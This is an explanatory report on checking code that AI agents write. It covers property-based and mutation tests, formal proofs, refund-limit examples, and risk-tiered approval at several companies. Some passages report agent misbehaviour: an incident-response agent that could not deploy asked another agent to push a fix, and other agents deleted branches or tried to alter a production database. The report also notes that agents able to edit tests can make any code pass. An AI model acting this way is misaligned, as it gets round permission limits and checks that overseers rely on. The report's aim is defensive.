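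The share of companies that report an AI-caused outage can be a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 agent-written changes causes an outage. A company that merges 200 such changes a year has an 18% chance of at least one such outage. The chance rises to 63% at 1,000 changes and to more than 99% at 5,000. As companies use agents more, nearly all of them will eventually be able to report an AI-caused outage, even if agents make fewer mistakes per change than people do.

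The share of outages that involve AI code also has to be compared with the share of changes that AI wrote. At Bashi AI, agents wrote about 84% of merged pull requests. If their changes were as risky as people's, agents would also cause about 84% of the incidents that came from those changes. A headline could present that figure as alarming, although it would reflect only how many of the changes agents wrote. If agents caused 60% of the incidents, their changes would be, on average, less than a third as risky as human ones.

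To calculate this, a company has to record who wrote and approved every change, including the ones that caused no trouble. It also has to record direct actions separately. A deletion like the one at PocketOS belongs to no pull request, so it would otherwise be missing from the count or added to the failure rate of unrelated code.

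## Turning business rules into automatic checks

The accountant who knows the refund limit doesn't read pull requests, but they could help an engineer turn the limit into a test. If the team makes that test a required check, the pipeline checks every later change against the limit, even at 80 changes a day.

The shop needs to prevent three faults in its refund function. The function ignores earlier refunds, pays again when the provider's reply gets lost, and, even with a corrected limit, lets two support workers overpay an order by refunding it at the same time.

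### A rule with examples

The accountant and the engineer could start from one sentence: the money sent back for an order never exceeds what the customer paid. They might then agree on some examples for an $80 order:

| Already refunded | New request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | Pay $30 |
| $30 | $50 | Pay $50 |
| $30 | $50.01 | Refuse |
| $53.34 | The last of three identical items | Pay $26.66 |

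The last row specifies how to round the third refund, which the sentence does not. The sentence refers to money actually sent, because the shop's own records are too low after a reply is lost.

This takes perhaps an hour, and an agent can turn each row into a test. The test from the third row catches the missing limit. The other two faults get through because every row describes a single request that goes smoothly.

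An agent with a good specification can still write tests that miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source programs and had them write complete sets of tests. It then ran the tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each of which broke one requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faulty versions, and its test-writing took 37 minutes and cost $10.56 per program. When it wrote the programs from the same specifications, its code passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so it had interpreted most of the requirements correctly.

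The agents often wrote too few tests and left out combinations of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one. Testing only one refund per order leaves the same kind of gap.

### Property-based tests

A property-based test replaces fixed examples with a condition that should always hold and a generator that produces random inputs. For refunds, each input is a sequence of events:

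```
property test refund_limit:
    paid = random amount from $0.01 to $500
    order = new_order(amount_paid = paid)
    provider = new_fake_provider()
    repeat 1 to 20 times, choosing one step at random:
        - refund(order, random amount from $0.01 to paid)
        - send the previous refund request again
        - make the provider pay but lose its next 1 to 3 replies
        - move the clock forward by up to 7 days
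    check that provider.total_sent(order) <= paid
```

The fake provider pays whatever the code requests and counts every payment, including those whose replies get lost. Hypothesis, a widely used tool for Python, tries 100 random inputs by default. The first failure might be a sequence of 14 steps on a $317.42 order. The tool then shrinks it, which means removing steps and reducing amounts for as long as the test still fails:

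```
order paid: $0.01
1. refund $0.01  -> "refunded"
2. refund $0.01  -> "refunded"
total sent: $0.02
```

This makes it obvious that the function ignores the first refund. Once someone corrects the limit, the test fails again for a different reason:

```
order paid: $0.01
1. provider loses its next reply
2. refund $0.01  -> "refunded"
total sent: $0.02
```

A fixed test with a $30 refund on an $80 order would have missed the duplicate payment, because two $30 payments total $60, which is below the limit. Checking a second property, that each accepted request is paid exactly once, would catch the duplicate at any amount.

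The test still misses overpayments caused by simultaneous refunds, because it runs refunds one at a time. Each refund reads the total refunded so far, sends the money and saves the new total, so the steps of two refunds can interleave in 20 sequences. If two $50 refunds are made on an order with $50 left to refund, 18 of those sequences overpay. The test covers only the other two, in which one refund finishes before the other starts.

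A model checker is a tool that can try every order of steps in a simplified model of a system. *RECEIPT* (2026) used two model checkers on a protocol for passing messages to agents, and let the modeled program stop between any two steps. The protocol violated five of seven required properties without its safety rules and none with them. *MemTX* (2026), which covers agents' memory, checked about 5.5 million states of a small model with three simultaneous transactions. These checks are thorough only for the model, which somebody has to keep consistent with the real code.

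Agents can write property-based tests, with mixed results. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents look for them using the documentation. The share they found ranged from 42.1% to 83.4%, depending on the model. Bugs that appear only over several calls, like the missing refund limit, were the hardest to find.

Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs when told to use Hypothesis and test the whole specification, but 39.3% when asked only for a failing test, because it usually stopped after one bug.

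In a sample of failed property-based tests, 31% discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% drew values from the wrong range. An agent testing refunds could easily discard such inputs by treating requests that add up to more than the payment as invalid. The test then couldn't reveal that the code fails to limit total refunds to the amount paid. A reviewer with little time should therefore read the input generator first.

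Property-based tests also find bugs in widely used software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They judged 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid, which works out at about $10 per valid bug. The real cost may be higher, because the sample left out the lowest-ranked fifth of the reports.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tested ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three. The tests worked less well where a program doesn't expose the behaviour being tested. The refund test would have this problem if it could check only the shop's records and not the money sent.

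Fixed examples are still useful alongside random inputs. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a model write both kinds of test for 16 programs with edge-case bugs. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13.

### Injected faults and safe retries

The fake provider that pays and loses its reply is an example of fault injection, making part of a system fail on purpose during a test. An engineer can also stop the program after the provider has paid but before the shop saves the refund, restart it, and check whether it requests a second payment. Fault injection catches the lost-reply fault, but it catches the missing limit and the simultaneous refunds only if the test includes those too.

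Most of the effort goes into building a stand-in that behaves like the real provider, and the test covers only failures that somebody thought of. For example, if the stand-in never delays a payment, the test won't expose code that relies on checking for an earlier payment.

The usual fix is an idempotency key. According to *Idempotent requests*, when a request reuses a key, the payment company Stripe returns the first result again, even if it was an error, but rejects the request if details such as the amount have changed. *API idempotency* describes similar protection at Adyen, another payment company, whose accounting rules also block most double processing when a shop modifies a payment.

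The key is easy to get wrong. If the code creates a new key for each attempt, the provider treats every retry as a new refund. If it builds the key from the order number and the amount, a customer who returns two identical $30 items in separate parcels may be refunded for only one. The shop should create one ID per refund, save it before the first attempt, and use it as the key for every attempt.

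Idempotency keys also expire, in as little as 24 hours at Stripe. The clock step in the property test can catch a retry sent after its key has expired, but only if the fake provider also expires keys.

An idempotency key takes only a few lines of code and prevents the lost-reply fault until the key expires. It doesn't enforce the refund limit, and it doesn't stop two support workers from both issuing a refund, because their refunds have different keys.

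### A limit in the database

The shop can also have its database reject excessive refunds. The database could store a running refund total for each order, with a constraint that the total can't exceed the payment. If an $80 order already has $30 in refunds and two $50 refund requests arrive, the first raises the total to $80. The second would raise it to $130, so the database rejects it. This works even if both requests arrive together, because the database updates the order's total for one refund at a time.

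The constraint has to apply before the money is sent. The original function records a refund only after sending it, so adding the constraint at that step would make things worse. Suppose a customer who has already received a $30 refund on an $80 order requests another $60. The function sends $60, the database rejects the record, and the "on any error" handler sends the $60 twice more. Unless the payment provider blocks any of these refunds, the customer ends up with $210, compared with $90 without the constraint.

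A safer version reserves the amount first:

```
function refund(order, amount, refund_id):
    in one transaction:
        if refund_id is new:
            add amount to order.refund_total   (refused if above amount_paid)
            save_refund(refund_id, order, amount, "pending")
    if status(refund_id) is "pending":
        payments.send(order.payment_id, amount, key = refund_id)
        set_status(refund_id, "paid")
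```

A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the provider's reply gets lost, the refund stays pending and the shop can retry it with the same key. The shop has to stop automatic retries before the key expires and let a person check what happened.

The database limit alone catches the missing limit and the simultaneous refunds. It misses a $30 refund that the provider pays twice, because the database records only one. With the key added, this version prevents all three faults.

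The constraint also creates some work. If the provider rejects a refund because the customer's card account has closed, the shop has to release the reserved amount. And if a manager wants to give an unhappy customer more than the purchase price, the constraint blocks that too.

Unlike a test, the constraint also applies when scripts and agents change the refund total directly, except when their account has permission to remove the constraint. *Mnemosyne* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' actions. The model proposes an action, and separate software carries it out only if the action meets the declared constraints.

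### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes in code. A tool makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss a similar mistake in a real change.

Suppose the shop has corrected the limit to subtract earlier refunds, and a mutant removes that subtraction. The agent's original three checks still pass, so the team learns that it needs a test with two refunds. A mutant that reduced the three payment attempts to one would also survive, because none of the checks makes a payment fail.

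Mutation testing doesn't directly detect any of the three refund faults. For example, if the code never subtracted earlier refunds, there is no subtraction for a mutant to remove. The surviving retry mutant could still lead someone to test failed payments and discover the lost-reply fault.

A system at Meta generates tests from a concern written in plain language. For the shop, the concern could be that refunds might exceed what customers paid. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system uses an AI model to write mutants related to the concern, keeps those that the existing tests miss, and writes new tests to catch them. In a privacy trial, it processed 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 9,095 such mutants and 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed at two events, but considered only 36%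 relevant to privacy.

Meta would have thrown out 277 of the 571 tests if it had kept only those that raised line coverage. But every new test has to pass on the current code, so if the refund limit is already missing, the system treats the faulty behaviour as correct.

Running a ten-minute set of tests on each of fifty mutants takes more than eight hours on one machine, so a team might test only its payment code this way, or run the tests overnight. Reviewing the mutants can be a bigger burden than running the tests. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and at Meta a quarter were trivially identical to the original code. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) concludes that a few well-chosen mutants are more useful than many easily generated ones, because reviewing useless mutants can take more effort than the easier generation saves.

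### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that code follows a rule for every possible input, and a program checks each step. For the refund limit, let P be the payment and S the total refunded so far. S starts at 0, which can't exceed P. The corrected function accepts a refund of amount R only if R ≤ P − S, so the new total, S + R, is at most P. A refused refund leaves S unchanged. The limit therefore holds after any number of refunds.

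The same proof would fail for the original function, which accepts any refund up to P, and that failure would expose the missing limit. The proof misses the other two faults because it models each refund as a single step that always gets a reply. It would have to include lost replies and simultaneous requests to catch them.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary tests can miss. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 134 of those 425 solutions, or nearly a third, AI auditors found a test that the accepted fix passed and the agent's version failed. The paper puts the share at about a quarter, which is closer to the share of all 500 tasks.

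Proofs used to take too much work for most software because experts had to write them by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, can now write whole proofs and does better than specialised systems. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed the proofs for 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) in a benchmark for Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker.

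Larger projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-part projects. One example is a bank ledger with the rule that a new account starts at zero. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the rules but finished only 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. Newer models will probably do better. The benchmark mostly leaves out code that does several things at once, so it provides little evidence about simultaneous refunds.

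For now, a proof makes most sense for a small piece of code that handles a lot of money, such as the function that decides whether to accept a refund. Sometimes the old code can serve as the rule. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it gives the same results. This approach doesn't help with a new feature such as partial refunds, and it preserves any mistakes in the old version.

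### Stating the right rule

All of these checks depend on someone stating the right rule. If the rule is wrong or incomplete, a passing check can do harm, because people may stop looking for a problem they think it covers.

For example, a function that refuses every refund satisfies the refund limit, so the shop also needs a rule that it pays every valid refund within the limit. The limit also ignores chargebacks, in which a customer's bank reverses a payment. If the bank returns an $80 payment and the shop then refunds $80, the customer has received $160, but the shop's refunds still equal the payment, so a formal proof that the code obeys the original limit would remain valid.

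Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on about 95% of tasks when given a correct formal specification, up from 85% without one. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but about seven percentage points remained after accounting for that. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by AI models. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

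The researchers used the accepted fixes and the hidden tests to prepare the correct specifications. A team adding a new feature has neither, so it should expect a smaller gain.

A specification in structured English also helped the agent, with 97.8% of solutions passing the hidden tests. But only 80.0% passed both the tests and an audit for differences from the accepted fix. With formal specifications and proofs, almost no solutions that passed the tests failed the audit. Writing the rule down therefore helps the agent, but the team still needs a strict way to check the result.

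People make mistakes in rules too. Ye and colleagues used agents that could prove a rule impossible to satisfy or show that the reference code broke it, and found several errors that human reviewers had missed. In a conference keynote, Kim (2026) recommends both trying to prove a proposed rule and testing it on the real system. Sergey (2026) reports that property-based tests were surprisingly good at finding faults in AI-written formal rules, and better than symbolic analysis of the formulas.

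The shop could test its rule on last year's orders. If 40 of them break the limit, the accountant can work out whether each was a mistake or an exception that the rule should allow.

### Rules that agents propose

An agent can suggest rules for the accountant to confirm, which is quicker than writing them from scratch. Amazon's coding agent Kiro can turn written requirements into property-based tests. When a test fails, the user can change the requirement, the code or the test. For bug fixes, Kiro first states the conditions under which it thinks the bug occurs and what should happen instead, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before Kiro writes any code. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar routine, in which a person approves an AI-written specification before the agent starts to write, test and fix code in a cycle.

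An agent can only suggest checks for rules it can infer. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78% of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation, but documentation doesn't help if the refund limit isn't written anywhere. Agents also can't always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a dictionary-like object in a popular Python library didn't behave like a dictionary, but the maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to.

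AI-written rules may also be weaker than human-written ones. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), human-written properties caught more mutants than AI-written ones for most of the programs, though the models included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old.

Reviewers can end up approving a long specification as carelessly as a long diff. The typical specification in Egashira and colleagues' benchmark has more than 5,000 words, and few accountants would read one closely. A specific case is easier to judge, such as whether a customer who paid $80 and has already received a $30 refund should get another $60.

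Meta tried something similar with its engineers. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old code and failed on a proposed change. After automatic filtering, they asked engineers whether each of 41 such changes in behaviour was intended. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

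The wording of the question affects whether an engineer notices the mistake. An engineer who is told that an order now accepts a second refund is likely to answer that partial refunds are supposed to work that way. The mistake is hard to miss if the message gives the amounts, such as $90 refunded on an $80 order.

### Keeping the rules away from the agent

An agent that can see a test can write code that satisfies only that test, and one that can edit the test can make any code pass. The shop could show the agent the rule but hide some of its test cases.

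Hidden tests seem to catch somewhat more mistakes than the tests agents write themselves. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) made 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them, while the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. Adding the agents' tests to the hidden tests and the projects' existing ones caught only another 5.2%. Hidden tests aren't necessarily thorough, since these still missed nearly a quarter of the mutants.

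Hidden cases also lose their value if the pipeline reports each failing input and the agent keeps trying. Property-based tests are less affected because they can generate new inputs on every run. The team should save any failing case, or it may not be able to reproduce the failure later.

The rule files also need an owner other than the agent or the person who launched it. Ye and colleagues took only the parts that an agent was allowed to write and put them into a fresh copy of the project before grading. A pipeline can do the same by restoring the rule files, the fake provider and the test settings from the main version before it runs the checks. Anthropic engineers quoted by Second Thoughts said that agents building the company's source control system sometimes broke core constraints to follow a pattern that should never have been allowed.

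Separate ownership slows down legitimate changes to the rules, because they have to wait for the owner. That delay would be useful for the refund task. Allowing partial refunds makes any old test that forbids a second refund out of date, but if the accountant owns that test, the agent's change can't merge until the accountant decides what limit should replace it.

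## Deciding which changes need a person

Most changes don't affect refunds or any other business rule. Many of the shop's 40 daily changes only reword a page or move a button, but reviewing them takes time away from changes that could lose money. Under risk-based review, a classifier (usually an AI model) assigns each change a risk tier, which determines how many people have to approve it.

The shop's five engineers together have 600 minutes a day for reviews, or 15 minutes for each of 40 changes. If 60% of the changes skip human review, the other 16 get 37.5 minutes each. In return, the shop accepts the harm from changes that the classifier wrongly passes. If 1% of the 24 unreviewed changes contain a mistake that a reviewer would have caught, and such a mistake costs $2,000 on average, the expected cost is $480 a day.

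Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more reviewers catch when they have more time. Suppose they catch 40% of serious mistakes when they spend 15 minutes on a change and 60% when they spend 37.5 minutes. To catch as many serious mistakes as reviewing every change would, the classifier has to send people at least two-thirds of them (0.4/0.6). Choosing changes at random would send only 40%. If the extra time didn't help reviewers, the classifier would have to send every serious mistake. These catch rates are assumptions, and none of the three companies below has published its own.

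### Vercel's two tiers

In its largest repository, Vercel uses a classifier that reads each change's diff, title and description and rates the change as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests, refactorings and features behind a switched-off flag are low risk, and an agent can approve them. Two fixed rules override the classifier. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to certain protected files always need a person's approval.

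Before the experiment, people had approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel concludes that mandatory review was already "theater". The data don't establish this, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

The classifier first labelled changes silently for about three weeks while engineers corrected its instructions. It then showed its labels to everyone, and the agent started approving changes only after that. Vercel also decided in advance which revert and rollback rates would end the experiment.

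Now 58% of pull requests merge without a human reviewer, and the average merge time has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Each reviewer handles just over five pull requests a week, down from 13, and large high-risk changes get their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raise security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. They may be reading more carefully, or repeating the risks that the classifier lists in its comment.

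Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Engineers chose which changes went into the reviewed group, which Vercel calls a control group, and they probably chose the ones they were least sure about. Even if review made no difference, there is about a one in five chance that both reverts would fall in that group.

### Intercom's approval agent

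Intercom divides the approval decision among several AI agents. They check whether the description of the change explains the problem, whether the code does what the description says, and whether the change is logical, safe and consistent with the company's practices. The system does not approve large changes and tells the author to split them. Any engineer can ask for a human review instead.

In a pilot with more than 100 pull requests, engineers reverted none, and approval was 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile. A pilot of this size can miss a problem. If 2% of such changes needed a revert, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 changes. In the first four weeks of wider use, another 497 changes went from writing to production without a person involved.

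Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures group changes by who wrote them, regardless of who approved them. Agents were involved in 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, but the system approved only about 19% without a person. The low revert rates therefore mostly describe agents' changes that people had approved. The few changes that people still write may also be unusually difficult.

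### The Claude Code team's three tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses three tiers. @IT gives these examples:

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

Low-risk changes still have to pass automated code and security reviews. Any finding blocks the merge until the author fixes it or explains why no fix is needed. A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its risk tier doesn't require it.

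The goal described in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, without increasing reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so in the refund example, the only person who looks at the change could be the one who forgot to mention the limit.

From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if a team goes from 1,000 merges with 20 reverts to 2,000 merges, and the share reverted falls by 40%, it has 24 reverts. The improvement can't be credited to the tiers alone, because Anthropic released two stronger Claude Opus models between July and September and the team kept improving its AI reviewer.

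The team does not yet have a mechanism that automatically requires more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved. In June, Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, still wanted experts to review security-sensitive code and lawyers to weigh legal risks (*Running an AI-native engineering org*, 2026).

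### What revert rates leave out

All three companies use reverts as a main measure of safety, but a revert is only one way to deal with a mistake. The Claude Code team can also turn off a feature flag or merge a correction, and neither counts as a revert. As agents make corrections quicker to write, a team may revert less often even if its code has just as many mistakes.

Like DORA's metrics, revert rates don't count mistakes that nobody has noticed. People have had less time to find faults in recent changes, so revert rates make a team that has just sped up look better than it is.

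None of these results comes from a controlled comparison. A company could run one by randomly requiring human review for half of its low-risk changes, then counting every repair over the next few months. Each group would need about 5,800 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Even if all of the roughly 400 weekly pull requests in Vercel's repository qualified, collecting enough for both groups would take 29 weeks.

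Checking a sample of the unread changes, as Anthropic does, takes less time. According to Clinton, its sample favours riskier changes. If the shop's engineers spent 15 minutes on each of two unread changes a day, they would check 40 in 20 working days. If the classifier had wrongly passed 5% of the unread changes, the engineers would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of those errors. These checks would reduce the time for each of the 16 high-risk changes only from 37.5 to about 35.6 minutes.

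### A one-line change to a rounding function

The original refund change would probably get a person's attention in all three systems, because it handles payments. A change elsewhere in the code can break the same rule without mentioning refunds.

Suppose a set of three items costs $80 and the product page lists each item at $26.66. A customer points out that the price should round to $26.67. An agent finds the function that the page uses and changes one line:

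```
function to_cents(amount):
-    return round_down(amount, 2)
+    return round_nearest(amount, 2)
```

The refund code uses this function too. Refunds for three separate returns used to total $79.98, but now they total $80.01, one cent more than the customer paid. If the database enforces the refund limit, it rejects the third refund and the customer gets nothing for the last item.

Vercel's classifier has to quote lines from the diff as evidence before it chooses a tier, and it defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of danger. Requiring quotes ties the decision to the code, but the only lines the classifier could quote here are about rounding. It has the same problem with code that leaves out a limit, because it can't quote a missing line.

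Vercel says it tunes the classifier to produce unnecessary reviews rather than miss risks. The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so about seven in every 100 could still merge unread. A stricter system would treat every change as high risk by default and require evidence that it is safe, for example that it affects only documentation. If half of the shop's 24 unread changes couldn't meet that standard, people would have to review 28 changes a day and would have about 21 minutes for each.

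Ownership rules can also miss the rounding change. GitHub lets a team list owners for files and requests a review from those owners when their files change. If the payments team owns the payments folder but the rounding function is in a shared folder, GitHub doesn't request a review from the payments team. The order of the list also matters, because the last line that matches a file takes precedence. If someone adds a line at the bottom that gives all JavaScript files to the web team, the payments team no longer owns the JavaScript files in its folder, even though its own entry hasn't changed.

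A classifier would do better if it looked at which other code uses the changed function. Intercom's system did something similar in a test on old pull requests. It flagged a one-line wording change, and engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

Marking everything that payments depend on as high risk would be safer, but shared functions are common, so more changes could need a person. If the number rose from 16 to 24, reviewers would have 25 minutes for each change instead of 37.5. Using the accountant's examples as tests takes less of reviewers' time. In one example, the correct refund for the last item is $26.66, so that test fails after the rounding change, provided that the pipeline runs the refund tests when shared code changes.

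### Approval rules in Claude Ship

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released tools that let other companies set up similar approval rules. The package has three parts: Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals can approve routine changes (*Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster*, 2026). PR Steward can't approve or merge anything, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, so fixing and approving stay separate.

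A team writes its approval policy in a file in the repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the file can set how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and whether Claude may approve it. Rules can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's estimate of the risk. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies, so a general rule for JavaScript files couldn't weaken a stricter one for payments.

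Some settings guarantee less review than they appear to. The author can count toward the required number of people, so a one-person rule may not require anyone else to look at the change, and a two-person rule may require only one colleague. Letting Claude approve a change doesn't automatically start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or tool has reviewed. The policy also can't block a merge unless the team makes it a required check in GitHub.

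Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, in which the system posts its decisions but doesn't enforce them. The shop could compare those decisions with its reviewers' decisions for a few weeks. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the policy is safe, since the reviewers might miss the refund limit too, so the engineers could also add a few test changes with known mistakes, such as the rounding edit, and see which tier each one gets.

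### Who may approve and what agents may do

An approval rule works only if the team knows who approved each change. At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through a person's account, so GitHub's records couldn't show who had decided. If every agent has its own account, the shop can exclude those accounts from approving payments code. Ownership rules restrict whose approval counts, but SSW, a software consultancy, warns that people with permission to bypass the rules can still merge without that approval.

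Each approval should also apply to one exact version of the code. Otherwise, a colleague could approve the refund change at 10:00, an agent could add a commit at 10:05, and the unread commit could merge a minute later. Manji uses a script to check that the approval and the passing test came before the merge and covered the merged version. The script reads GitHub's records, so it can also find merges made while someone had switched the protection off.

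The files that define the rules need the strictest protection. KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* advises teams to prevent developers from loosening the policy in a pull request that the looser policy then approves. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main version, so a looser rule can't take effect until it has merged. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, notes that the `/ship` command, which opens and manages a pull request, won't commit changes to such files. Tsuji, a developer whose team relies heavily on automatic merging, goes further and forbids AI from approving any change that lowers a quality standard, such as the required test coverage. Vercel's low-risk tier includes tests, so a change that deletes the test for a second refund might merge there without a person reviewing it.

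These rules don't cover direct actions such as the database deletion at PocketOS, so agents also need narrow permissions. Anthropic keeps a log of agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent deleted branches after misunderstanding an instruction, and in another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which helps if the reviewer has time to think about the request.

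Asking a person to confirm every command is less effective than screening commands with a classifier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the company's classifier blocked 89%. In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of confirmation requests. The experiment tested commands, not code review, and Anthropic ran it on its own product. The classifier still missed 11% of dangerous commands, so an agent that doesn't need to delete production data shouldn't have permission to.

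Agents can also get around their own limits by asking other agents for help. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could read production logs, write documents and post messages, but could not deploy code. After a model upgrade, it messaged an agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Human review stopped the fix. An organization deciding what an agent may do therefore has to consider which other agents that agent can contact.

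### Whether people should read every change

Some engineers reject automatic approval. KBY Technologies cites an engineer, interviewed by The Register, whose company lets Claude read the code's history but not change it, so that developers decide what to keep. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic as saying that most teams want a person to approve every change. Anthropic's customer training material still tells teams to require a code owner's approval.

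The best argument for universal review is that a classifier is most likely to fail when a change looks harmless. A payments engineer who happened to read the rounding edit might remember that refunds use the same function. With universal review, the shop doesn't have to predict which changes would benefit from such knowledge.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which Wang calls one of its two jobs, along with finding problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head, and that practitioners are testing whether this works. According to @IT, team members ask Claude to explain a part of the code when they need to understand it. The explanation helps them find out what the code does, but it won't include unwritten rules such as the refund limit.

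The main argument against having a person review every change is that reviewers run out of time. Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes OpenAI's AI-assisted reviews and argues that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. If a person must approve everything, the shop's reviewers have at most 7.5 minutes for each of 80 daily changes.

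At the other extreme, a team could stop reading code and spend the time on tests, monitoring and recovery. Intercom points out that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. The one incident in Vercel's experiment also came from a change that the classifier had marked as high risk and a person had approved. Neither fact shows that human review is useless, because when every change needs a person's approval, every harmful change that gets through will have been approved, and the outages don't include the mistakes that reviewers stopped.

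The value of having people read code depends on how many defects they catch that the other checks miss. In the earlier example with 40 changes a day, 0.36 defects a day got past both the tests and the AI reviewer. If people read everything and caught a quarter of those, they would stop one defect about every 11 days, after roughly 110 hours of reading. That much reading would be worthwhile to stop a fault that overpays $32,500 in refunds, but not to stop a misplaced button.

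This favours reading some changes rather than all or none, as long as the tiers reflect the possible harm reasonably well. A team with very good tests could leave more code unread, but people would still need to approve changes to the tests and business rules.

### Limits on open changes

Tiers reduce the number of changes that people have to read. A team can also limit how many changes agents can have open at once. If the limit is 20 and engineers review 10 changes a day, Little's law gives an average wait of two days. Once 20 changes are open, an agent has to wait for one to merge or close before opening another.

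The programming-library project Effect had no enforced limit on pull requests. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* recounts how a maintainer asked a contributor not to send a hundred a day, and the contributor gave the agents a target of 99. The project received 207 in three days and used up its quota of machines for automatic checks. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take about 52 hours. Some of the changes fixed real bugs, so a strict limit would also have delayed useful work.

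Mergify, which sells merge queues, limits its AI tool for repairing configuration files to five pull requests per repository and 20 per organisation in 24 hours. This prevents sudden floods of pull requests, but the limit doesn't adjust to how fast people review them. If 20 changes arrive each day and people review 10, the backlog grows by 10 a day.

PostHog, which makes product-analytics software, takes the opposite approach. *10,000 PRs a month is easy* reports that some PostHog engineers have about 40 pull requests open at once and that the company wants to go further. Agents keep the changes up to date, fix failed checks and respond to comments before a person looks at them. Reviewers are spared unfinished work, but they must still review each finished change unless its tier lets it skip review. If each of the shop's five engineers had 40 changes open, reviewing all 200 at 10 a day would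 take 20 working days.

A limit on the number of changes can also encourage agents to put more code into each one, so the shop should limit size too. Small changes make the tiers more useful. Suppose partial refunds take 1,000 lines of code, of which 80 calculate and send the money. In a single pull request, all 1,000 lines count as high risk, and a reviewer with 37.5 minutes has 2.25 seconds per line. If the 80 lines are in their own pull request, the reviewer has 28 seconds for each, and most of the remaining code can go into lower tiers. The reviewer still needs to know about any related change to the rounding function, even if it's in a different pull request.
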